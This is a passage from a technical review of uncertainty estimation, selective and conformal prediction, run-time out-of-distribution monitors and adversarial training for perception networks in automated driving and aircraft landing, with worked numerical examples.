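If the prediction is wrong by 10 pixels, the loss is 13.2 for σ = 2, 2.8 for σ = 10 and 3.9 for σ = 50, so training favours a σ close to the actual size of the error. The network learns to predict a large σ for distant or half-hidden objects. On an unfamiliar object, though, σ may also be wrong, because it is itself an output of the network.

The other two methods are often too slow at run time. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network design that needed 128 passes with dropout to estimate the uncertainty of one output. At SMIRK's 51.6 milliseconds per image, 128 full passes in sequence would take 6.6 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 128 metres. Even two passes would exceed SMIRK's limit of 100 milliseconds. Parallel hardware reduces the delay, and a network with dropout only in its last layers repeats only those layers.

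The extra passes that dropout sampling needs don't always improve on softmax confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used each method to decide which ImageNet photographs a network should classify. When the network classified 60% of them, its error was 10% with softmax confidence and over 20% with dropout sampling. On two collections of smaller photographs, the methods performed almost equally well.

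Ensembles also need calibration. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Timans and colleagues in which an ensemble's intervals contained the true box only 21% of the time. A conformal method, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, contained it 88% of the time, against a target of 90%. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares an ensemble with dropout for predicting vehicle paths. Dropout gave wider regions in the scene shown, but after a conformal step both methods came close to their 95% target. If a team will calibrate the output anyway, an estimate that takes little compute may be enough, as long as it ranks easy and hard cases correctly.

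### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs. If it declines 2,000 inputs that include 400 of the errors, it makes 100 errors on the remaining 8,000. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.25%, with 80% coverage. The system must still handle the 2,000 declined inputs, including 1,600 that the classifier would have got right.

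A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every threshold. For a model with a 5% error rate, declining inputs at random would leave the risk at 5% whatever the coverage, while a perfect confidence score would bring it to zero at 95% coverage. The curve depends on how the scores rank the inputs. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves that ranking unchanged, so it can correct the confidence percentages without making them any better at separating correct predictions from errors.

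Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee:

1. Sort m labelled held-out inputs by confidence.
2. Try a threshold and count the errors among the accepted inputs.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate from that count and the number of accepted inputs.
4. Lower the threshold if the bound is below the target and raise it otherwise. Repeat about log₂ m times.

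If δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, each step may use an equal share of it. For k errors among n accepted inputs, the bound b solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉.

In the example, the classifier made 100 errors in 8,000 predictions, a measured error rate of 1.25%, but the bound with δ = 0.1% is about 1.8%. To guarantee an error rate of 1.25%, the classifier would have to decline more inputs.

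A strict error target can greatly reduce the share of inputs a model answers. With δ = 0.1%, an older ImageNet network could answer 65% of photographs for a target error of 10%, 49% for 5%, and only 26% for 2%. The guarantee requires the held-out inputs to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, although the model then answers fewer inputs or can't reach the target.

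It also covers only the average over accepted inputs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images show half-hidden pedestrians, and the classifier declines 480 of them along with 1,520 others. It then answers 84% of the ordinary images but only 4% of those with half-hidden pedestrians. The error rate can still be 1.25%, even though the classifier declines nearly all the images where the car most needs a prediction. Teams should therefore set a minimum coverage for each important group as well as a maximum error rate.

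Refusing to predict can also be dangerous, as when SMIRK's safety cage rejects a real pedestrian. Geifman and El-Yaniv count all errors equally and leave separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of refusing to answer, a model can give several possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses how many it needs to include the correct one at a stated rate:

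1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score that is higher when the prediction is worse, such as s = 1 − p(correct class).
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest.
4. For a new image, report every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 images and α = 10%, q is the 900th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 15%. In the temperature-scaling example, the three probabilities at a temperature of 2 were 74%, 16% and 10%. The prediction set is therefore "pedestrian or cyclist", and the car can plan for both.

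The method assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 999 calibration images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. The method works for any network, but a poor network produces large sets. When Taylor and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with a total error budget of 10%, one configuration stayed within it, with an error of 8.5%, but its sets contained an average of about 41 classes per object, which is too many to be of much use to a car.

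### Average and conditional coverage

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer. The 90% guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and new images, but a team normally calibrates only once, so its own coverage can fall below 90%. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested this by drawing 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs each. The average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the calibration sets gave at least 90%. With a stricter formula for the threshold q, 99.6% of the calibration sets reached 90%, and the average prediction set grew from 1.8 classes to 2.4.

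Average coverage, like an average miss rate, can hide poor results for a group such as children. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. A team can calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, but it needs enough examples of each and has to know which group an input belongs to at run time.

### Conformal boxes on driving data

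Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to the boxes around road users in three driving data sets. They compared a fixed margin with one that grows with the predicted σ. They allowed a 10% error rate for each of a box's four coordinates. In the worst case these errors never coincide, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 100% − 4 × 10% = 60%. Coverage here is the share of true boxes that lie completely inside the enlarged ones. Overlap is the intersection over union of the two boxes.

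| Data set | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | Overlap, fixed margin | Overlap, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Scaling made the boxes fit more tightly but reduced coverage by two or three percentage points, though it stayed above the guaranteed 60%. In another KITTI test, which also predicted sets of classes, halving the allowed error rate per coordinate raised coverage with scaled margins from 76% to 88% and lowered overlap from 76.7% to 70.2%. An emergency braking system would probably need an even higher coverage target and therefore larger boxes, which could make a pedestrian on the pavement appear to be in the road.

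Although the CODA images were new to the network, which had been trained on BDD, Ries and colleagues calibrated the margins on other CODA images. The result therefore supports recalibrating with labelled data from the new domain, but it does not show that the old margins would have held.

Aviation researchers have tried the same approach to find runways in camera images. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), coverage often exceeded the 70% target, and stricter targets generally required larger bounding boxes.

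### Distribution shift and video frames

A shift in the data can remove the coverage guarantee without warning. Long and colleagues calibrated for 90% coverage on clean photographs and tested on noisy ones. Coverage was 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the most severe. They also tested methods that allow for limited shift. Under mild motion blur, one of these raised coverage from 87% to 96%, but the typical prediction set grew from 1.8 classes to 6.8. All the methods degraded under stronger corruption.

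If only the mix of images has changed, a team can weight the calibration scores, as in the earlier correction for covariate shift, and take their weighted quantile. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes that the guarantee then depends on correct weights. In practice, the team has to estimate these weights.

Shift can also make the sets too large. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which researchers calibrated path predictions on slow vehicles and applied them to fast ones. Coverage was 99.8% against a target of 90%, because fast vehicles follow straighter paths. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but they report no test from fast vehicles to slow ones, where the sets might well have been too small. For pedestrians' paths, coverage averaged 90.9% across five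 new scenes after the researchers recalibrated on half of each scene's test data.

The car's own behaviour can also cause a shift. If the car uses calibrated regions to keep further away from people, those people may move differently from the people in the calibration recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes recalibrating on data collected with the new controller and repeating this until the regions stabilise.

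Correlated video frames break the assumption in another way. They carry less information than the same number of independent images, so the formula greatly understates the uncertainty in q. Uncovered cases can also cluster in a few encounters, as missed detections do.

One remedy is to calibrate on whole encounters, with one score for each. The score could depend, for example, on the detector's highest confidence in the person while the car can still stop. The guarantee then applies to encounters, if they are exchangeable. It requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded encounters, so a team that wants to detect the person in time in 999 of 1,000 encounters needs at least 999 recordings, however many frames each contains.

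### Objects that the detector never proposed

Ries and colleagues' margins apply only to boxes that the detector has produced. If the detector misses a person completely, there is no box to enlarge, no σ and no set of classes, so the output is the same as for an empty road.

Developers can include missed objects in a guarantee by calibrating the detector's confidence threshold. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, do this first, then calibrate the margins and classes for the remaining boxes. For a limit α on the average share of objects missed per image, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

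n/(n + 1) × (average share missed in n calibration images) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 100 images and a limit of 20%, the average share missed in calibration can be at most 19.2%. This is below 20% because the calculation allows for the detector missing everything in the next image.

Taylor and colleagues tested this step with a 20% limit on missed objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car that brakes for each one. The researchers cite a similar problem in medicine, where a lung nodule detector produced 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three readers had marked, but 118 for those with less agreement among readers.

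Even with the threshold close to zero, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects, so no threshold could meet the 7% limit in SMIRK's requirements. However, that limit covers only pedestrians within 50 metres, and these data include other kinds of road user. Finding the missed objects requires a better detector or a source of information that doesn't depend on the detector's boxes, such as SMIRK's radar or a track from earlier frames.

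## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs at run time

A network can give a confident answer about an image unlike anything in its training data. Developers therefore often add a monitor, a run-time check that accepts or rejects the network's input or output. Most research on monitors concerns these unfamiliar inputs, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learned traffic signs from pictures taken in Nevada and is then shown a European sign, or a billboard with an elephant on it. If the network has no way to decline, it answers with one of the signs it knows, so its answer is unreliable even when its confidence is high.

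A monitor usually calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The methods differ in what the score measures.

### How OOD detectors work

One approach measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. Let φ(x) be the features that the network calculates just before its final layer, μ_c their average over the training images of class c, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary, separately and together. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of the usual variation:

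M(x) = min over c of √[(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)].

Suppose images of pedestrians average 2 on one feature and 1 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and the features vary independently. An image at (3, 1) scores 1. An image at (2, 2) is just as far from the average in ordinary distance but scores 5, because the second feature varies much less among pedestrians.

Outside-the-Box, a simpler method by Henzinger and colleagues, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It is fast and needs no threshold, but one odd training image can make a box much larger.

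The network's output can also supply the score. The simplest choice is softmax confidence, which the previous section discussed. A training method called outlier exposure makes confidence more useful for this purpose. Developers collect images that belong to none of the network's K classes and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly on them. They do this by adding to the usual loss

λ × the average over these outliers of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k.

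With two classes and λ = 1, an outlier adds 1.20 to the sum being averaged if the network assigns the classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 0.69, the minimum, if it assigns 50% to each. Training therefore pushes the network toward equal probabilities for the outliers in the collection, but these may not resemble the ones it encounters on the road.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 94%, and so do scores of 14, 11 and 10. The energy method keeps this information by using

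S(x) = ln Σ e^(z_k),

which is 4.1 in the first case and 14.1 in the second. (Energy itself is usually defined as −S, so familiar images have low energy.) Familiar images tend to produce larger raw scores. If nearly all of them have an S above 10, the monitor would reject the first image despite its 94% confidence.

Other methods model the images without using the classifier. A density method estimates how common an image's properties are in the training data, for instance by fitting a distribution to brightness and rejecting images at either extreme. A reconstruction method, such as the one SMIRK uses, trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and rejects any image the network rebuilds badly.

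### Benchmarks for near and far outliers

Researchers test these monitors by mixing ordinary test images with images from other sources. Far outliers show a different kind of scene, such as photographs of objects for a network trained on textures. Near outliers show something new in a similar setting, such as letters for a network trained on digits. Many benchmarks also include distorted copies of familiar images.

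The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen OOD image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. Azeem and colleagues compared 19 monitors on a small network that reads handwritten digits, and the table shows the AUROC of four of them. GradNorm computes its score from the network's gradients. The Japanese characters serve as near outliers.

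| Test images | Softmax | Energy | GradNorm | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with noise | 61% | 65% | 89% | 66% |
| Digits with higher contrast | 46% | 41% | 20% | 49% |
| Digits with inverted colours | 56% | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| Rotated digits | 62% | 61% | 79% | 67% |
| Japanese characters | 82% | 82% | 84% | 97% |

GradNorm was the best of the 19 on noise and rotation, but its 0% on inverted images means it scored every one of them as more familiar than every normal image. Averaging all five rows would hide this.

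The results come from one small network, so they are weak evidence about which monitor would suit a car. Some of the scores may also have the wrong sign. MaxLogit, a monitor that uses the largest raw score, should rank images much as energy does, yet the results Azeem and colleagues report for the two monitors add up to 100% in all five rows. A team should test the monitors on its own network, separately for each kind of change, and check whether a higher score means the input is more or less familiar.

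An unexpected obstacle on the road is a near outlier. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a segmentation study in which Blum and colleagues trained a network on the Cityscapes street images, whose classes do not include dogs. The network therefore cannot correctly label the pixels of a dog crossing the road.

An obstacle benchmark that evaluates a monitor pixel by pixel can make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose an image has 2 million pixels and a lost tyre covers 1,000 of them. A monitor that flags 95% of the tyre's pixels and 1% of the others has an AUROC of at least 94%, but fewer than 5% of the pixels it flags belong to the tyre. The benchmark should therefore also measure how many obstacles the monitor finds, at what distance it finds them, and how many false obstacles it reports per kilometre. It should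 include shadows, drain covers and other harmless things that a monitor could mistake for obstacles.

### SMIRK's anomaly detector

SMIRK's anomaly detector is an autoencoder, the kind of network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It reduces each input to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original size. If the input has n pixel values x_i and the rebuilt version has values x̂_i, the reconstruction error is

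e(x) = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̂_i)².

SMIRK rejects the input if e(x) is above 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that SMIRK would reject roughly as many validation images as there were outliers in the validation set. Judging by the shares in the development data, that set had about 64 outliers, all showing the same cylinder. This is a narrow basis for a threshold, although the detector later rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the verification data.

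At first the developers gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but a cone or a sphere barely changed the reconstruction error because the background fills most of the image. They then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object. Stretching the contents of the detector's box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The final version therefore checks only the object, so a team that also needs to check the surroundings would have to run two autoencoders.

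The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people when they were close to the car. The developers attributed this to a lack of close-up training images and switched the check off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

In the verification tests within 80 metres, the autoencoder rejected 93% of the false detections and only 1.8% of the correct ones. But nearly every image showed a person, so correct detections far outnumbered false ones and only one rejection in ten was right. That share would be higher on a road where the radar often reported objects other than people.

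Because the autoencoder runs only after a detection, it can cancel one but cannot reveal a person whom the detector missed.

### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

A network can be right about an input that its monitor finds strange, as with the construction worker whom SMIRK's detector recognised and its safety cage rejected. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject wrong outputs instead of strange inputs. If f is the network and Ω(x) the correct answer, they define the network's scope as

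D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, which are called out-of-model-scope. This definition depends on the network, so retraining changes what the monitor should reject.

They also object that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. When they brightened photographs of ten classes of animals and vehicles in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the images become out of distribution. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one at the first step.

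To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it in 54 scenarios, combining three image collections, two network designs and nine OOD sets per collection: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with deliberate attacks. With new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers.

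The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends on how common OOD images are, so it could be far larger in practice. Suppose a network errs on 6.3% of familiar images and on all images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector would miss 6% of the errors in a test with equal numbers of each, but 86% if only one image in 100 showed a new class.

Real monitors are imperfect on both kinds of input. Suppose 20% of a network's errors fall on unfamiliar inputs, where the monitor catches 95% of them, and 80% fall on familiar inputs, where it catches 30%. Overall it catches

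0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 30% = 43%.

Perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs would raise this only to 44%. Catching 40% instead of 30% of the errors on familiar inputs would raise it to 51%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they counted the errors or the out-of-distribution (OOD) images each monitor caught. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no clear lead on OOD images.

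They suggest improving monitors that learn from the training data by leaving out the images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but in a two-dimensional map of the features, including those images made the boxes much larger. Across the 54 scenarios, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were correct stayed at about 68%.

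### Why unfamiliarity still matters

Guérin and colleagues object mainly to how researchers evaluate monitors. Researchers can use the same Mahalanobis or energy score to detect either unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs, and labelled test images make it easy to count the errors a monitor catches.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs as such is still useful because an OOD detector needs only ordinary training images, whereas examples of errors are scarce. A team with 127 misclassified training images has little data for learning what errors look like, and some of the most dangerous errors will occur in situations that nobody has recorded.

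Unfamiliar inputs are also worth detecting when the network's output is right. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck, which belongs to a known class but appears in an unusual position. Recognising one such truck is weak evidence that the network will recognise the next, since the verification data may not have contained any. The team would want to know that such scenes occur, and could save the image for labelling.

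It therefore makes sense to judge a monitor by the errors it catches, but also to record unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues add that a team should test the monitor on every threat found in its safety analysis, because one that catches errors well under one threat may do badly under another.

### Three monitors for aircraft landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both approaches on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They ran three monitors in series:

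1. The operating-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was within a standard approach cone, for instance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
2. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
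3. The out-of-model-scope monitor was a version of Outside-the-Box, fitted only to the network's raw scores for correct detections.

They count any monitor that uses the network's features or outputs as an out-of-model-scope monitor. By that definition, the Mahalanobis and energy methods belong to the third group, although most papers call them OOD detectors.

The network was a small version of YOLO trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The researchers tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a box that did not match it closely. The table's second and third columns are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from the published results.

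| Monitors | Errors not rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the number of undetected errors but rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced the undetected errors to about 12%, so the monitors performed only slightly better than chance. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because their separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, but this is weak evidence because the gains from random rejection would add up in much the same way. The researchers conclude that the monitors leave too few usable images for a safety-critical system.

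Another reason for the operating-domain monitor is that nobody has claimed the network works outside the approach cone. The monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the data contained no weather information.

The researchers then corrupted the test images to compare the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results, converted into shares of the wrong and the correct outputs.

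| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | Out-of-model-scope: errors caught | Out-of-model-scope: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

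Under noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected correct outputs more often than wrong ones. It relies on the network's own raw scores, which the noise also disturbs. The OOD monitor does not use the network, so it kept working when the network failed, which is a strong argument for having one. However, it caught the errors in noise and fog by rejecting nearly every image. Rejecting nearly everything is sensible when severe noise suggests a broken camera, but in severe fog the network was still correct about 71% of the time. Neither monitor was useful against medium frosted blur.

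### False alarms when errors are rare

The runway network erred on a fifth of the images. With a better network, a smaller share of alarms will be real, because there are fewer errors to find. If the network errs on a share r of images, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share d of the errors and a share a of the correct outputs, the share of alarms that are real is

rd / [rd + (1 − r)a].

Suppose a car's detector makes one error in 1,000 images, and the monitor catches 95% of errors but also flags 5% of correct outputs. At ten images a second, the detector makes 36 errors an hour. The monitor catches about 34 of them and raises about 1,800 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

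For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. That would still mean 34 false alarms an hour, too many if the car brakes hard at each one. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common errors are.

### Setting a threshold without knowing the threats

For a score that rises with suspicion, a lower threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, compared ways of choosing it. They took 24 monitors and nine threats, again covering new classes, altered images and attacks, and tuned each threshold on four sets of images:

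- familiar images only
- familiar images and the threat that the monitor would later face
- familiar images and the eight other threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

Thresholds tuned on the actual threat worked best, but a team can do this only if it knows which threat to expect. When the actual threat was unknown, adding the other threats to the tuning data made the results worse by one measure of balance between caught errors and false alarms, and made no significant difference by another. One example suggests that this happened because the mixed threats included strange images that the network classified correctly and nearly normal images that it got wrong. These images spread out the scores of both correct and wrong outputs, which made the best threshold harder to find.

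For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning on familiar images alone:

1. Run the network on held-out familiar images and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. Calculate the monitor's score for each image.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate

g = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted).

4. Choose the threshold with the highest g.

The team should then test the threshold on separate images, including examples of every threat it does know about.

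For example, a threshold that rejects 60% of wrong answers and accepts 95% of right ones has a g of 0.75. A lower threshold that rejects 85% of wrong answers and accepts 80% of right ones has a g of 0.82, so the procedure chooses it. A threshold that rejects everything has a g of zero. The researchers first used F1, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejected answers that are wrong. In 116 of 864 trials, this produced a threshold that rejected every image. They fixed the problem by balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers in the tuning set. Tuning with F1 then caught more errors than tuning with g but also rejected more correct answers.

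For a car, g has a serious drawback because it does not account for how rare errors are. The threshold with the best g in the example rejects 20% of right answers, which at ten images a second means about 7,200 false alarms an hour. A team should first decide how many false alarms the car can tolerate and then catch as many errors as possible within that limit. The team also needs enough errors to tune the threshold. If the network is wrong on one image in 1,000, a set of 10,000 held-out images contains only about ten errors.

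The study by Dang and colleagues covers image classifiers, and they have yet to extend it to object detectors.

### Checks across time, physics and sensors

A monitor can also use several images to reduce false alarms. If false alarms occur independently on 5% of images, requiring three suspicious images in a row reduces them from 1,800 an hour to about 4.5. The monitor would still catch 86% of errors that last for three images, if its detections were independent too. The real improvement will be smaller because neighbouring images resemble each other. Waiting for two more images also delays the alarm by a fifth of a second.

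SMIRK's rule that an object rejected once stays rejected has the opposite effect. Suppose the anomaly detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each image of a person. Over an approach of 40 images, it would reject 33% of people at least once. If SMIRK instead required three rejections in five images, it would reject fewer than 0.1% of people. Correlation between images would again make the difference smaller.

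Other checks compare outputs over time to find ones that cannot all be right. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that raise an alarm when an object changes class from one image to the next or suddenly disappears. A monitor can also check position. A person running at 15 km/h moves about 42 centimetres between images at SMIRK's frame rate, so if the reported position jumps by 3 metres, at least one of the two positions is probably wrong.

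Physical size provides another check. If the radar measures a distance d, the detector's box is h pixels high and the camera's focal length is F pixels, the object's real height is about

H = hd/F.

For SMIRK's camera, F is about 900. At 40 metres, a box 38 pixels high corresponds to a person 1.7 metres tall, and a box 120 pixels high to a person 5.3 metres tall. The upper limit can be fairly strict, but a strict lower limit would reject children and people who are half hidden. A team should therefore measure how often each rule rejects real people in each group, as it should for an anomaly detector.

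These checks are easy to understand and need little computing, but they have to be designed for each application, and they miss consistent mistakes. For example, they would miss the error if a detector mistook a life-size photograph on a bus shelter for a real person, because the figure has a plausible height and stays in the same place from one image to the next, and the radar would confirm that something is there.

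Checks over time and size also need at least one detection, so another sensor has to find any person the camera network never detects. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects, so it does not have to recognise people. The same rule would be impractical for a car on a road, because the car would stop so often that it would hardly move.

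A less drastic check compares the sensors. If the laser or radar detects an object in the car's path and the camera network doesn't, the monitor can raise an alarm. SMIRK has the information for this check but doesn't use it, because it brakes only when the camera network confirms a pedestrian. The disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The object may be a plastic bag or a person in a reflective jacket, so the developers have to decide in advance how the car should respond to such a disagreement.

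## Defending against and detecting adversarial inputs

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs deals with images that occur by chance, but an attacker can choose an image that both fools the network and evades the monitor. Under the standards, a patch that hides a pedestrian from the network is the security team's responsibility. Mohseni and colleagues still include defences against attack in their later taxonomy because these help limit a component's errors.

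Treating adversarial inputs as only a security problem or only a safety problem can leave gaps. Security engineers consider who might attack, what they would gain and what access they need, but their usual tools, such as encryption and signed software updates, do nothing against someone who sticks a printed pattern on a lamp post. Safety engineers measure the detector's errors, but they may treat an attack as another kind of image noise and test only a fixed set of altered images, when an attacker could use others. If a carmaker's safety team left attacks out, as SMIRK's developers did, and its security team looked only at the car's computers and radio links, nobody would test the detector against attacks. The safety engineers should therefore list the errors that could hurt people, the security engineers should estimate who could cause them and how easily, and one named person should be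 responsible for the result.

### Adversarial training and its price

According to Mohseni and colleagues, a typical algorithm for adversarial training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

(1 − λ) L(f(x; θ), y) + λ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y).

The first term is the ordinary loss on image x with label y, which keeps the network accurate on normal images. The second is the loss under the most damaging alteration δ that changes no colour value by more than ε. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Laboratory experiments commonly use ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 256 levels.

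Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 95% on the original image and 30% on the worst altered version. The losses are 0.05 and 1.20. With λ = 0.5, the weighted total is 0.63, and 96% of it comes from the altered version, so training focuses on reducing that loss.

Nobody can calculate the most damaging alteration exactly for a large network, so the training software searches for a damaging one in several steps. With ten steps, each update takes about twelve passes through the network instead of one, so a one-day training run takes about twelve days. Faster methods use a single step or reuse calculations from the ordinary update.

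The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how much accuracy is lost by making networks robust to attack. It ranks networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, each tested with a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under these attacks, here with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
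|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2018, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 5.2% to 12.9%. The best network has nearly closed that gap, but its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images, and attacks still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. On a harder task with 100 classes, the top network correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.66% under attack. In April 2026, the newest entries on the ten-class list still dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may just have stopped submitting results.

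Network size also affects robustness. In one study of three networks trained by the same method with 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 58.5% for the smallest to 63.4% and 66.1% for the larger ones. A carmaker that needs an answer within 100 milliseconds may not be able to run the largest network.

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of alteration used in training. A limit of 8 levels of change per colour value allows only faint noise across the whole picture. A patch on a coat changes a small area by much more, so a high leaderboard score under this limit is weak evidence that a detector will resist a patch.

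### Certified defences and randomised smoothing

The search in adversarial training may miss the worst alteration. Certified training instead calculates an upper limit on the worst-case loss, for example by bound propagation, and trains the network to reduce that limit. Mohseni and colleagues report that some of these methods make training take hundreds of times longer, while one that needs less computation is unstable and sensitive to its settings. The loss of accuracy seen in the verification competition also appears on RobustBench. One certified network listed there, published in 2020, classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, and its developers can prove that its classification is both correct and robust for 32.24%.

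Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify each copy and take the most common answer.
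3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If p is above 50%, the answer is certified for every alteration shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof uses the fact that altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. For any network, the probability of the original answer is then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 50% as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

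Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 and the network answers "pedestrian" on 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image. With 99.9% confidence, the probability p of that answer is at least about 97.6%, so the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.98, or about 0.49. Cohen and colleagues certified correct classifications for 49% of ImageNet photographs under any alteration with an L2 norm below 0.5.

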